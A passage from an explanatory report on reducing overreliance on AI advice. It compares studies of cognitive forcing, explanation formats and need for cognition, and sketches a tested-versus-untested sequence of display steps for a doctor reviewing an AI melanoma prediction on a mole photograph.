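| Wang and colleagues | Graph instead of text, on verbal puzzles | No reliable change | Fell by 19.5 points |
| Cau and Spano | Local explanation instead of a general one | Fell from 28% to 11% | Rose from 17% to 24% |

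The evidence in the table is too weak to support a rule that people who enjoy thinking need forcing or graphs while everyone else needs local explanations. Cau and Spano's result comes from 133 decisions, and the 95% interval for the interaction's odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 25. In their earlier analysis of the job applications, they found no significant difference in accuracy or overreliance between people with low and high need for cognition, although those with higher scores were more confident. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or cognitive load in a separate paper on loan approvals.

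The results of the meal experiment are also less clear than they look. With the ordinary displays, people low in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often, but largely because they more often chose another wrong ingredient. Forcing raised their correct answers by 17 points, compared with 21 points for people high in need for cognition, and only the high group improved significantly on the full task. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* likewise reports that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations.

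These experiments also tested different changes. Cognitive forcing adds work, graphs reorganise an argument, and local explanations replace general information with details of one case, so there is no reason to expect the same people to benefit from all three. Researchers measured need for cognition with only four or six questions and split participants at the median score, so the same person could count as "high" in one study and "low" in another.

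For now, designers have better reason to fit explanations to the task than to the user's personality. Wang and colleagues found the reversal between verbal and visual puzzles in all four of their measures of reliance. A system that adapted to personality would also have to test its users' personalities, and it could give some users the display that suits them worst.

### The mole display as a sequence

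These remedies can work together if the doctor's display becomes a series of steps. Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Explanation Design Through Interaction Patterns in Human-AI Decision Support*, propose designing explanations in this way, with patterns that set out when each explanation appears and when the user has to respond. A sequence for the mole might look like this, with the original photograph on the screen throughout:

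| Step | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own judgement | The doctor records "harmless", "suspicious" or "unsure" | Tested: forcing designs including this one reduced overreliance, with no clear gain in total accuracy |
| 2. AI advice | The system reports melanoma with 87% confidence | Tested after an initial answer in many experiments |
| 3. One explanation | A heatmap marks the ragged lower edge | Tested in this order on visual puzzles, with no gain in accuracy |
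| 4. Prompt to check | The system asks the doctor to compare that edge with the rest of the border in the photograph | Not tested in this form |
| 5. Further formats on request | The doctor can open the written reason and the closest melanomas and harmless moles | Researchers have tested similar choices, without showing that they reduce errors |

The doctor then makes a final decision. Researchers have not tested the whole sequence, and the results for separate steps don't guarantee that it would work. For example, people who have already answered once may pay less attention to a later prompt.

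The heatmap comes before the written reason because doctors in the X-ray experiment did worst on wrong findings when given only a written reason. But the case for including any explanation by default is not strong. When Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's answer and then an explanation, the explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. If the heatmap had the same effect here, moving it to the last step would be better.

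The prompt is meant to get the doctor to check the explanation against the photograph. It names specific evidence because a general instruction to be careful is easy to ignore. Since harmless moles can also have ragged edges, the prompt should also include a question about evidence that could count against the AI's conclusion, such as whether the mole has stayed the same for years. To answer it, the doctor would have to ask the patient rather than rely on the display.

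A prompt based on the AI's own explanation can't reveal what the AI has overlooked. If the AI called a melanoma harmless because it missed a patch of unusual colour, the prompt would probably direct the doctor somewhere else. The best protection in that case is the doctor's own examination before seeing the AI's answer, provided the doctor doesn't just click through to reach it.

The sequence would also take the doctor another 20 minutes for 40 photographs if it added 30 seconds to each. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. A clinic could require the prompt only when the AI is unsure or disagrees with the doctor, but it would risk missing errors that the doctor and the AI both make. It could also require the prompt in a random sample of the other cases to estimate how common those errors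 are.

Researchers could test the sequence by comparing it with the original display and with versions that each leave out one step, using the same cases and AI outputs. They should score cases with right and wrong AI advice separately, as in the factorial test of combined explanations. The trial should run long enough to show whether doctors still examine the photograph once the prompts become routine.
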